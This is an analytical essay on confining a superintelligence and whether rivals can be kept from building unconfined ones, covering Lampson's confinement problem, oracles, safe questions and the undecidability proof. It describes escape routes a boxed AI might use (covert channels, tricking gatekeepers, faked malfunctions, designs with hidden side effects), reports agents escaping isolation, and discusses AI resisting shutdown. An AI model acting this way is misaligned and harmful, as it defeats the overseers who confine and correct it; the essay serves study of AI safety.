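# Containing a superintelligence, and whether others can be kept from building an unconfined one

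## The argument and its terms

Containment, also called confinement or boxing, means keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system from affecting the world except through channels that its operators allow. Some AI developers and commentators have hoped that containment could make even a superintelligence safe to build, by letting operators put it where it could do no damage and take only its answers. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, includes the question of why we can't just keep the machine in a box without internet access.

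The usual answer is that a box that lets the system inside do useful work will probably not hold forever if that system is much cleverer than the people guarding it, and that even a box that did hold would do nothing about the systems other people build and run without one.

### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a review of the book, Brundage (2015) describes a superintelligence as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". Nobody has built one yet, so the argument has to draw on evidence from weaker systems and on theoretical reasoning.

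The box is the whole arrangement of hardware, software, rules and people that does the containing. A channel is any path, intended or not, by which the contained system can affect something outside, and a gatekeeper is a person who talks to the system or can let it out. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, put the engineering task more formally. On the account that he and a co-author give in a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, the confinement problem is to restrict an AI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for a system at or above human level across a wide variety of domains.)

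Containment comes in degrees. A model on an air-gapped machine, which has no network connection, can reach the outside through the screen, the disks that technicians carry in and out, and perhaps unintended physical side effects. A chatbot without tools usually runs in a data centre full of networked computers, but it is only permitted to output text for a person to read. An agent with internet access is much less contained. It pursues a goal over many steps by opening web pages, running programs and sending messages, often without a person approving each step.

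An escape happens when a system gets out of its box against its operators' wishes. It would be an escape if the model on the air-gapped machine exploited a software fault to hide a copy of itself on a technician's disk, and the copy then started up on a networked computer. Another escape occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A release happens when the operators choose to let a system act outside a box, so it doesn't require a security failure. The chatbot's developer might give it a browser and a payment account because customers will pay more for an assistant that books flights than for one that only describes them. The distinction is less clear when a system persuades its operators to let it go, because they choose the release but the system has influenced their choice.

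A free-roaming AI is a highly capable system that acts in the world unconfined, whether it escaped, its owners released it, or it was never confined. A capable enough agent that its developer connects to the internet from the first day is one example. The term is useful because the danger depends on the system's abilities and goals, and hardly at all on how it came to be unconfined.

### Why anyone would want a box

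Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or humanity want, so that it is safe even when unconfined. A developer who had aligned a superintelligence and could verify this would have little need to confine it. Developers want confinement because the system may not be aligned and nobody can yet check whether it is.

Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between two ways to get alignment wrong. In a technical failure, the program does not work as its makers think, and in a philosophical failure, it works as intended but they intended the wrong thing. Bostrom's stock example of philosophical failure, from a 2015 talk, is an AI with the goal of making humans smile. While it is weak, it does amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds a more effective method and takes control of the world to fix electrodes to people's facial muscles.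 Bostrom called this a cartoon, but it shows why checking is hard. The weak system's good behaviour was real, yet it was no evidence of how the strong one would behave. In the same talk, Bostrom called for values that match ours in every new context a system may meet, beyond the familiar ones where people can easily check. Tests cover only contexts that somebody thought of. Makers cannot fall back on an algorithm either, because Alfonseca and colleagues have proved that none can decide for every program whether running it will do harm.

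A machine might try to leave its box without being hostile. The standard explanation, which Sotala and Yampolskiy trace to Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that more resources and continued existence help with nearly any goal. A system that pursues its goal efficiently will therefore tend to copy itself, break into other machines and acquire what it can, unless its goals discourage this. The argument is a deduction from the economic theory of rational agents, and it covers only systems that pursue goals in the sense that theory requires. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an oracle, a system restricted to answering questions, could be safe if it were "just a calculator" that computed what people asked and took no goal-directed action of its own. That may be right, but the safety would then depend on how the system works internally,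 which its makers would also have to verify.

Boxing, or confining a system, is a precaution against harm from a system that people don't fully understand. Bostrom's book classes boxing as a way to limit what a system can do, as opposed to shaping its goals.

### Where the argument comes from

Both worries are older than the technology. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing granted the off-switch for the sake of argument but did not count on it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes him as writing in the same year that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control".

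The statistician I. J. Good first addressed the problem of multiple builders. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He was optimistic. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He guessed the date would be 1978.

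Three years later, Good (1965) turned to control in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, and argued that it could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first one would be the last invention that man need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso implies that the machine might resist. It is also nearly circular, because the machine would already have to be controllable for us to trust what it told us about controlling it. As Gizmodo pointed out, people who quote the passage usually omit the proviso, and they also omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he warned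 elsewhere that a superhuman machine might find ways, including social manipulation, to stop people from resetting it or shutting it down.

Of the works discussed here, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the first to contain both halves of the argument. Vinge was responding to Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, who had proposed confining superhuman devices physically or by rules so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical", and asked readers to imagine themselves locked in their own houses, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.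 At that ratio, the prisoner has a year of thought in about half a minute of the masters' time. The masters still set the pace of the conversation, so he gets no extra chances to speak, but he has far longer to prepare each sentence. Vinge considered this the mild case, and called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from ours in kind, as ours differs from a dog's, which would not reach human insight however much it was sped up.

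Vinge's thought experiment is vivid, but it appeals to intuition. He did not say what the advice would be or why the masters would act on it, and a reader who imagines warier masters may not be persuaded.

He was blunter about competition. The economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance in automation is so compelling, he wrote, that forbidding it by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that safety rules built into a machine's own mind, if strict enough to be safe, would leave it clearly inferior to the "unfettered versions", so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. The second argument matters more here because it implies that the more effective a restraint is, the more likely people are to do without it.

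Bostrom gave the argument about escape its best-known form in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015). He argued that a secure software environment might not hold the AI, since even human hackers find bugs all the time. Unplugging the network cable might not be enough either, because human hackers get across air gaps by tricking employees. The AI might also use its own circuitry to make radio waves, fake a malfunction so that programmers open it up, or hand over the blueprint of an attractive technology with a hidden side effect. Bostrom said we should not be confident of keeping a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever", and added that "Sooner or later, it will out."

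Doubt that containment will hold does not by itself justify confidence that it will fail. That confidence requires a claim Bostrom left unstated, that some chance of escape recurs and does not dwindle away. He concluded that the system must share our values so that it is safe even when it escapes, and he saw no way around this.

### The argument in six steps

Put together, and with the claim about time written in, the argument runs as follows.

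1. A box is useful only if something comes out of it.
2. A system much cleverer than its guards can misuse what comes out.
3. Small chances of escape add up over time.
4. Some owners will release their systems.
5. Others can build a system without a box.
6. So containment alone does not prevent catastrophe.

Premises 1 to 3 concern a single box, and premises 4 and 5 concern the world around it. The conclusion also relies on an unstated premise that an unconfined superintelligence of unverified alignment could well cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks such a system would be harmless, or that the world could easily stop it, has no reason to accept step 6, even if containment fails.

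The claim about time is less innocent than it looks. A box with a one per cent chance of failing each year, independently of other years, has about a 63 per cent chance of failing within a century. But if the yearly chance starts at one per cent and halves every year, the total never passes two per cent. So the premise needs a risk that persists, and a defender of boxes may reply that guards learn. (The prisoner may learn as well.)

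One of the two claims about the world concerns owners who confine a superintelligence and then let it out, and the other concerns people who never confine theirs. A frontier developer, meaning an organisation that trains the most capable systems of its time, can keep its own model under the strictest guard and still have no say in what a rival does. How long its lead lasts depends on the catch-up time, which is how long other builders take to match a capability after it first appears. A developer can also help everyone else catch up sooner by publishing a model's trained parameters. The result is called an open-weight model, and anyone with enough hardware can run it.

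Each half of the argument could hold even if the other failed. Soon after Bostrom's talk, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued in a long post, *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, that even if a perfectly reliable box existed, terrorists could build a dangerous system and release it on purpose, or careless people could fail to use the box. The difficult problem of alignment would therefore remain, and the commenter considered this the more important reason to work on it. Another participant replied that boxing a superintelligence would still be extremely unsafe if only one team could build one. Both were right about their own case, so neither half is merely an addition to the other.

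No single remedy answers both the claims about the box and the claims about other builders. Better engineering might defeat the first but would not stop other builders, and a treaty that stopped every other builder would not make the box more secure. The burden of proof is also heavier for someone who relies on containment as a policy for the whole world, who needs every capable builder to adopt it and keep to it, while a critic needs only one exception. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point about regulation, which they say might fail catastrophically if even one nation does not cooperate.

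A single unconfined system is enough to defeat containment, though, only if it can do irreparable harm. Some authors whom Sotala and Yampolskiy survey expect a community of AI systems of roughly equal intelligence, which would police one another and stop any member that went wrong. This is a serious objection to the idea that one system could cause a catastrophe alone, but it does not support containment, because the policing systems would have to act in the world themselves, and most of them would have to be aligned.

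Karnofsky suggested a different response, in which the first team to have an oracle uses it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a rival system. If that worked, containing one system would also solve the problem of other builders. But the team would have to act on the oracle's advice on a very large scale, and presumably in a hurry, and the first two premises give reason to doubt that people can safely act on a boxed system's output.

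## Why a useful box lets something out

Suppose a research hospital has a superintelligence in a box and asks it to design a drug for a disease that nobody can treat. If no answer leaves the box, the hospital gains nothing by running the machine. If an answer does leave, chemists will make the molecule and doctors will give it to patients, so the system will have affected the world through a channel its operators wanted. It is therefore close to a truism that a useful box must let something out. The further premise that a much cleverer system can misuse what comes out is less obvious, and most proposals for safer boxes try to make it false.

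### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced this problem decades ago. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on her confidential data. The program must do its job and send its owner a bill, but it must not pass the data to the owner. Lampson asked how the customer could ensure this.

Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to confine it. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", because even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry information. He sorted the paths by which data might leave into three kinds. Storage channels use storage that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are ones the program needs for its work, such as the bill, whose exact amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are ones nobody intended to carry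 information, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared computer. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Even so, he was fairly optimistic. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer, not the program, determines what goes into them. She works out the bill herself from published prices, and the owner can accept it or refuse the job. The operating system can mask covert channels too, by slowing the program down or adding dummy activity until its outward effects match what she specified. Where that would hurt performance too much, she can settle for limiting how many bits get out. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 comment by Steven Lipner, who concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but covert ones only with an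 unreasonable loss of performance.

Masking works for the bill because the customer can compute what the bill should be. The hospital needs the machine because it cannot compute the drug itself. The machine's operators must therefore leave its answer at least partly unmasked, however well they close every other channel.

Lampson also set aside the harm that matters most to the hospital, which is that a program may "not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program, but it troubled him less than leaking because wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence for a claim. That reasoning works for a payroll program, but if a drug injures people ten years after they take it, the evidence comes too late for a refund to help much.

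Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the confinement problem to AI. Lampson's program needs its owner to be outside to receive the data, but a boxed AI may not need an accomplice, because the people who read its answers will act on them. Yampolskiy claimed only that his proposed protocol "might delay" the bad effects of superintelligence while people enjoyed some of the good ones. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for general readers, he thinks long-term, secure confinement is unlikely to be possible, and hopes to give researchers a little more time.

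For the box itself, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, drew up six requirements. A container should:

- block unintended inputs and outputs;
- keep the system from altering log files and debugging information;
- support reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the system down and that it cannot remove;
- make every run exactly repeatable;
- let operators restore the hardware to a clean state after a test;
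- keep experiments that share hardware from communicating.

An air gap helps only with unintended channels. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, though Babcock and colleagues believed that engineers could build software that did, mostly from existing techniques. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) gave guidelines for building it. The aim was to let researchers test systems they did not understand, and the six requirements look right for that. But they do not help the hospital judge an answer that leaves through the permitted channel. Babcock and colleagues left that to the developers' policy. They advised that past some level of intelligence nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and that at a higher level even its logs need great care.

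### A world from which nothing leaks

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter box. In a talk reported by the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed creating AI inside simulated worlds with no input from outside and no "red pills", which let people out of a simulation in the film *The Matrix*. Researchers could watch what happened inside, but the minds there must not be able to tell how anyone reacted.

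By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a truly leakproof simulated world was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI system that is useful or even interesting to people must have some effect on them. At a minimum they must observe it, and whatever they observe is information that has left the simulation and can change what they do. Nothing would leak from a simulation that nobody observed, but nobody would have a reason to run it. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. He was more hopeful about weaker systems, which people might observe for an initial period without giving them control over anything.

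The argument is sound, but it sets such a strict standard for "leakproof" that a box could fail it without being dangerous. If a simulated world had a single lamp on the outside that lit up when its inhabitants discovered electricity, one bit would leak, and it is hard to see what harm that could do. To show that the system itself could get out, Chalmers needs the further claim that a very clever mind can do a great deal with a very small leak, at least when it knows something about the people watching.

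He therefore wanted to keep information from leaking in as well. But the hospital cannot ask for a drug without revealing that there are bodies outside the simulation and that they suffer from this disease. It must also supply real chemistry and biology, or the drug will work only on simulated patients. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, adds that operators cannot know how much a superintelligence would infer from any question they ask it. Training current language models on enormous amounts of human writing breaks the rule against outside input before anyone asks them a question.

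### Alice

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give a more direct argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first describe an AI that is safe but useless, because its computers lie under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody may go near them. Next they let it talk to one person, Alice, through whom its developers hope to obtain miraculous new technology. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will almost necessarily have to do many things that she does not fully understand. At that point, they argue, the AI can act in the world through her.

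At the hospital, Alice is a chemist. The system gives her a forty-step synthesis, and she understands every reaction. But she cannot say why the finished molecule has a particular side chain, because the reason depends on interactions in the human body that nobody has mapped. Whether the side chain is there to cure the patient or to serve some other goal of the system's, she is helping to achieve that goal, and the work feels the same to her.

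The system does not have to manipulate Alice for this to happen, because she is only doing what the hospital hired her to do. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people often take the example to mean that a smart enough AI could talk even the most paranoid guard into doing its bidding. They think it likely could, but whether people can resist persuasion is a separate question. Choosing staff more strictly would not help, and neither would requiring two people to approve every synthesis, since both would approve a promising drug.

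With a wholly new drug designed by a superintelligence, the hospital loses most of what normally protects people who carry out designs they don't understand. A bricklayer need not follow the structural calculations, and few pharmacists could derive the action of every drug they stock, but usually somebody else understands the design or long experience stands in for understanding. The inspectors can also foresee nearly as much as the human designers can.

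In this example, once the AI can affect the world, safety depends on the system's aims and on how much of its work people can check. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion, that "you lose the safety in the process". The example doesn't support this, because if the system aims only to design the best drug, Alice is carrying out a design with no hidden purpose and the patients do well.

### What the hospital can check

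People can check a good deal about a drug designed by a confined superintelligence. Chemists can confirm that they have made the requested molecule, and a laboratory assay shows whether it binds to the protein it should block. Tests on cells and animals expose many poisons, and a clinical trial shows whether patients get better. None of these checks requires anyone to trust the designer. Doctors already rely on trials when they prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

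It is harder to establish what else the drug might do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare verifying that a superintelligence's invention has no hidden effects to understanding a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick you. An experiment can show within days that the drug binds to a protein, but showing that it does nothing else means ruling out other effects in every patient, in every circumstance, for the rest of their lives. If a trial of *n* patients finds no cases of some harm, the researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, which for 3,000 patients is one in a thousand. If ten million people then took the drug, 10,000 could be harmed even though the trial was conducted honestly and found no cases. The calculation also doesn't cover harm that begins after the trial ends.

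Ordinary drugs carry the same risks, but nobody chose their side effects to get past the tests. Many molecules treat the disease, and a designer who knew the tests and meant harm could look for one whose damage appears too late or too rarely for a trial to catch.

Even a superintelligence might not be able to find such a molecule. Human bodies vary, biologists have measured them poorly, and a system that cannot run experiments may be unable to predict a subtle effect with any confidence. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" but does not show that anyone could make it. This is the least certain step in the case against the boxed drug designer. The hospital cannot settle the matter by testing, because a sabotaged drug would also pass its tests. It can reduce the risk by waiting longer and treating fewer people at first,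 but this delays the cure.

### Oracles

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* grants that oracles are not particularly safe but calls them "strictly safer" than AIs that act freely. An oracle without a factory cannot manufacture a means of escape. Oracles may also be easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Sotala and Yampolskiy list confinement and oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term.

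"Answers accurately" is clear enough for a question with one right answer, but the drug request may have thousands, and the oracle chooses among them. This weakens one of the paper's proposed checks, putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie goes undetected only if they all tell the same one. The check is a good way to test whether a given compound binds to a given protein. But honest oracles asked to design a drug would probably return different molecules, so the hospital would learn nothing from their disagreement. Asking one oracle to find fault with another's design seems more promising, but the critic would have to be honest and at least as clever as the designer.

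Operators can also ask only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, and then verify a random sample of the answers. They choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so it cannot behave well only on the questions that will be checked. If a thousand sampled answers are all correct, the error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the drug trial. This is a sound estimate of average reliability, but if the oracle answers a million questions and falsifies one, a sample of a thousand has only one chance in a thousand of including it. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a careless oracle than a treacherous one. The risk of detection might still deter an oracle if it expects to lose more from being caught than it could gain from one successful lie.

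Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the motive for lying. They argued that most oracles would have a reason to gain control over the world by manipulating users through their answers. In their counterfactual oracle, a device occasionally and at random hides the answer from everyone, and a program later scores it against what turns out to be true. People read the other answers, but those earn no score. A system that optimizes only for its score will therefore write every answer as if nobody were going to read it, because influencing the reader gains it nothing.

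The hospital could use this design to ask whether a compound will succeed in a trial that it is going to run anyway, since the result will arrive whether or not anybody reads the prediction. It could not use the design to get a new drug, because somebody would have to make the hidden molecule and give it to patients before a program could score it. The method also assumes that the system cares only about its score, and people wanted a box in the first place because they could not verify such claims about a system's goals.

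### Safe questions

Yampolskiy's protocol also restricts the questions. He defines a safe question as one that a human could have answered without the AI. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer and thinks they are equally likely to succeed. Each would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which one to try first, and the answer fits in a single bit.

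Suppose that exactly one of the cures works. If the scientist tosses a coin, the working cure arrives after four and a half years on average. With a correct answer from the AI it arrives after three years, and with a malicious one after six. Compared with the average for a coin toss, the AI can therefore save or waste a year and a half, and a malicious answer delays the cure no longer than an unlucky toss would. Few other proposals put so definite a limit on the harm an answer can do.

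The limit holds for one question, and the hospital will want to ask more. Twenty one-bit answers single out one course of action from about a million. Two hundred single out one possibility from about 10<sup>60</sup>, a common rough estimate of the number of possible drug-sized molecules. If the hospital lets the AI choose between two chemical modifications two hundred times, it ends up with a molecule of the AI's design. A chemist flipping a coin could have made any one of those choices, but would have practically no chance of making them all the same way the AI did.

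More valuable answers are also harder to bound. A choice between two known candidates saves some time. Picking one of ten thousand existing drugs takes about 13 bits and might reveal an overlooked use for a drug that already has safety records. A new molecule could cure a disease that nothing else cures, but it would have no such records. A treatment made of several new parts that interact in the body might do even more, but it would need far more testing than a hospital could manage. Babcock and colleagues wrote that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers is effective but would "severely hamper" its usefulness.

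A few bits are not always harmless either. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to Lampson's fallback of limiting how much information gets out. Suppose the sender and an outside recipient can both reason, and share enough background knowledge to recognise which fact would do the most damage. The sender then needs to transmit only the value of that fact, and one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person has a particular illness. A tight limit on leakage therefore does not by itself guarantee that the harm will be small. The guarantee holds if the sender is not strategic, if the parties lack the shared knowledge, or if the channel carries less information than the most damaging fact contains.

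This argument applies only if the recipient is capable of exploiting the signal. If only the scientist learns the answer, and can use it only to decide which trial to start first, the limit set by the coin toss still holds. That limit becomes doubtful if another AI system outside the box can see which trial starts first and has some use for the signal. Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may need to limit the harm from hidden communication because they cannot count on preventing it.

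### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People can rely on some outputs without trusting their source, and this is the best reply to the case against useful boxes. Finding the two prime factors of a thousand-digit number may be beyond every computer in the world, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them takes a moment. Formal proofs can also be checked easily, because they are written in a language so exact that a fairly small program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. Finding such a proof may take a superintelligence, but a correct checker will reject any supposed proof of a false theorem, however clever its author.

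This is a real exception to the premise that a cleverer system can misuse whatever comes out of its box. It also restores much of Lampson's masking. The operators write the theorem themselves, so the system has only to supply a proof. They can let the checker read it, report a pass or a failure, and delete it, and then roughly one bit has left the box. (Mathematicians would hate this, since they usually want to read the proof. But an author can write a valid proof in many ways, and the choice among them could carry a message.)

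The method also works outside pure mathematics, wherever engineers can state exactly what they want. They can do this for many algorithms and for parts of software and chip designs. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues does not rule this out, because it concerns methods that must work for every program, and here the system has to prove something about only one. A box that produced only verified software could be very valuable, and some of that software might help engineers build better boxes.

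However, the checker may be wrong. It is software running on physical hardware, and it has to read whatever the superintelligence sends. Babcock and colleagues warn that even an image could contain an attack on the program that processes it. Engineers can greatly reduce this risk by keeping the checker small and running several versions written independently by different teams. They cannot eliminate it, but they are much more likely to get a small checker right than a complete theory of what a superintelligence might do.

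It is harder to be sure that the theorem covers what people need proved. A proof that a program sorts lists correctly does not rule out other effects unless the theorem excludes them, and people can exclude only the effects they thought of. Schroeder de Witt points out a related gap, which is that people may be able to certify code an AI agent writes, but this certifies only part of the agent.

The hospital would like a proof that the drug cures the disease and harms no one. Nobody knows how to write that claim in a formal language, because it would take a complete mathematical description of the human body. Researchers can instead write a claim about a model, for instance that the molecule fits a simulated protein to within a given tolerance. A proof of that claim would be only as good as the model, and a system that understood biology better than the model's makers might know where the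 model was wrong. The hospital could use the proof to skip some laboratory work, but it would still have to run the trial to learn whether the drug harms people.

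## The proof that containment cannot be computed

Suppose a confined superintelligence writes software, and its operators want a program that can read any other program and report, correctly every time, whether running it would harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can write such a program. The same six researchers had posted the proof as a preprint under the same title in 2016. The proof is short and correct, but it does not establish that a superintelligence cannot be contained.

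### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, which Alan Turing introduced in the 1930s. It has an endless tape divided into squares and a finite number of internal states. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, then follows a fixed table of rules to write a symbol there, move one square left or right and change its state. Such a machine would be very slow, but computer scientists accept that it can compute anything any computer can, an assumption called the Church–Turing thesis. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. An ordinary laptop is close to a universal Turing machine, but its memory is limited.

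Some programs halt, such as one that counts up from one until it reaches a hundred, and others run forever, such as one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program will halt. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no program can do this in every case.

Suppose a predictor could correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. We could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs the predictor to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. Contrary then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and halting if the prediction is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, the prediction is about Contrary itself, so it is wrong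 either way. Therefore no predictor, however fast or sophisticated, can be right about every program.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. But no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will run forever, because it might halt at the next step.

### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output R(D). The harming problem is to compute a function Harm(R, D), which returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE otherwise. The control problem is to compute Control(R, D), which lets R run on D if and only if Harm(R, D) is FALSE. They call these two problems together the containment problem.

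They then define a program, HaltHarm(T, I). It runs a Turing machine T on an input I and afterwards calls HarmHumans(), a procedure that does some definite harm in finite time. The proof takes five steps.

1. While T is running nobody gets hurt, because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape.
2. If T halts on I, HaltHarm moves on to its next line and harms people. If T runs forever, it never reaches that line.
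3. So HaltHarm is harmful on the input (T, I) exactly when T halts on I.
4. Anyone with a program that computed Harm correctly in every case could apply it to HaltHarm and (T, I), and so learn whether T halts on I.
5. They would then have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So no program computes Harm correctly in every case.

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program always answers it correctly. Control depends on Harm, which is undecidable, so containment in this sense is undecidable too. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine and that its programming language includes HarmHumans().

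They also state that a checker would have to simulate R in isolation to learn what it does. The proof doesn't need this claim, which isn't true in general. A programmer can see that a program is harmless without running it if its text contains no harmful instruction.

### Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742, and they know of no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the conjecture to make the proof concrete. Let T be a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. HaltHarm then does its harm if T ever finds such a number.

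The combined program is a few lines long, and a competent programmer can see what each line does. But it harms people only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which nobody knows. To classify this program correctly, a checker would have to settle the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran a harmless version for up to a million steps, and every test classified it as safe. After 1,001 steps, the tests did catch a similar program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million.

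Undecidability still allows a checker to be correct about a single program. The Goldbach program either does harm or doesn't, so if one trivial checker always prints "harmful" and another always prints "harmless", one of them is correct about it. Nobody yet knows which one, but a mathematician might find out.

A program can also search for exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, just as it can for Goldbach's. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, too many to check by hand, but software called Lean verified every step. If it stands, people can now certify that a program that would do harm only if it found an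 exception is harmless, because this requires a proof about one case rather than a solution to the halting problem.

Rules about secrets are harder to check than rules about harm. Pérez-Acle considers a program that receives one of two secret memos and must publish the same report whichever it gets. Suppose that with memo A it publishes a zero at once, and with memo B it first runs T and publishes a zero only if T halts. If T runs forever, the missing zero reveals which memo the program received. But an observer who has waited a year for that zero cannot tell whether it is late or will never come. Watching for long enough exposes any violation of the rule against harm, whereas it may never expose this leak.

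### Recognising a superintelligence

The second result in the paper rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can tell in every case which ones have it. Alfonseca and colleagues state this for any property of a Turing machine, which is too broad. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that it is easy to check whether a machine has at most 100 states, because that depends on its description and not on its behaviour.

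Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to superintelligence and conclude that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The theorem probably does not apply so directly. Two programs could give identical answers to every question, one within a second and the other after a billion years, and only the faster one would be superintelligent in any sense that mattered to its operators. Since both programs compute the same thing, Rice's theorem does not cover a property that separates them. The construction used for HaltHarm avoids this problem, because a program could run T and then, if T halts, start behaving as a superintelligence. This works if the definition of superintelligence allows a slow start.

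The practical conclusion is weak in any case. People judge ability by setting tasks, and a system that keeps solving problems that no expert could solve has shown its ability. It is harder to show by testing that a system lacks an ability it has never displayed, but anyone trying to contain a system would face that difficulty even without Rice's theorem.

### One program or every program

In February 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The reply traces the core of the proof to Rice and objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

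This objection is right, but it needs a qualification: HaltHarm is one particular program, and only its input varies in the proof. A developer who studies a single system may therefore have no general way to tell which inputs will make it do harm. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this to AI agents. Its example agent runs a program p on whatever the user sends and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. For some choices of p, no algorithm can decide for every input whether it is safe. Agents already write and run code, so this construction is less far-fetched than it was in 2016.

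But Franco and Gershenson designed their agent to do harm as soon as an unpredictable computation finished, and designers don't have to build one that way. CSER suggested that they could prevent an AI from running arbitrary subroutines. Even that restriction may be unnecessary, because an interpreter could run any program it receives but skip every instruction that would act on the outside world. It could simulate a universal Turing machine, as the paper assumes a superintelligence must, and its language could include HarmHumans(). Yet it would be harmless on every input in the paper's sense, and an engineer could prove this from its code. So the ability to run any program does not by itself make a machine's harmfulness undecidable.

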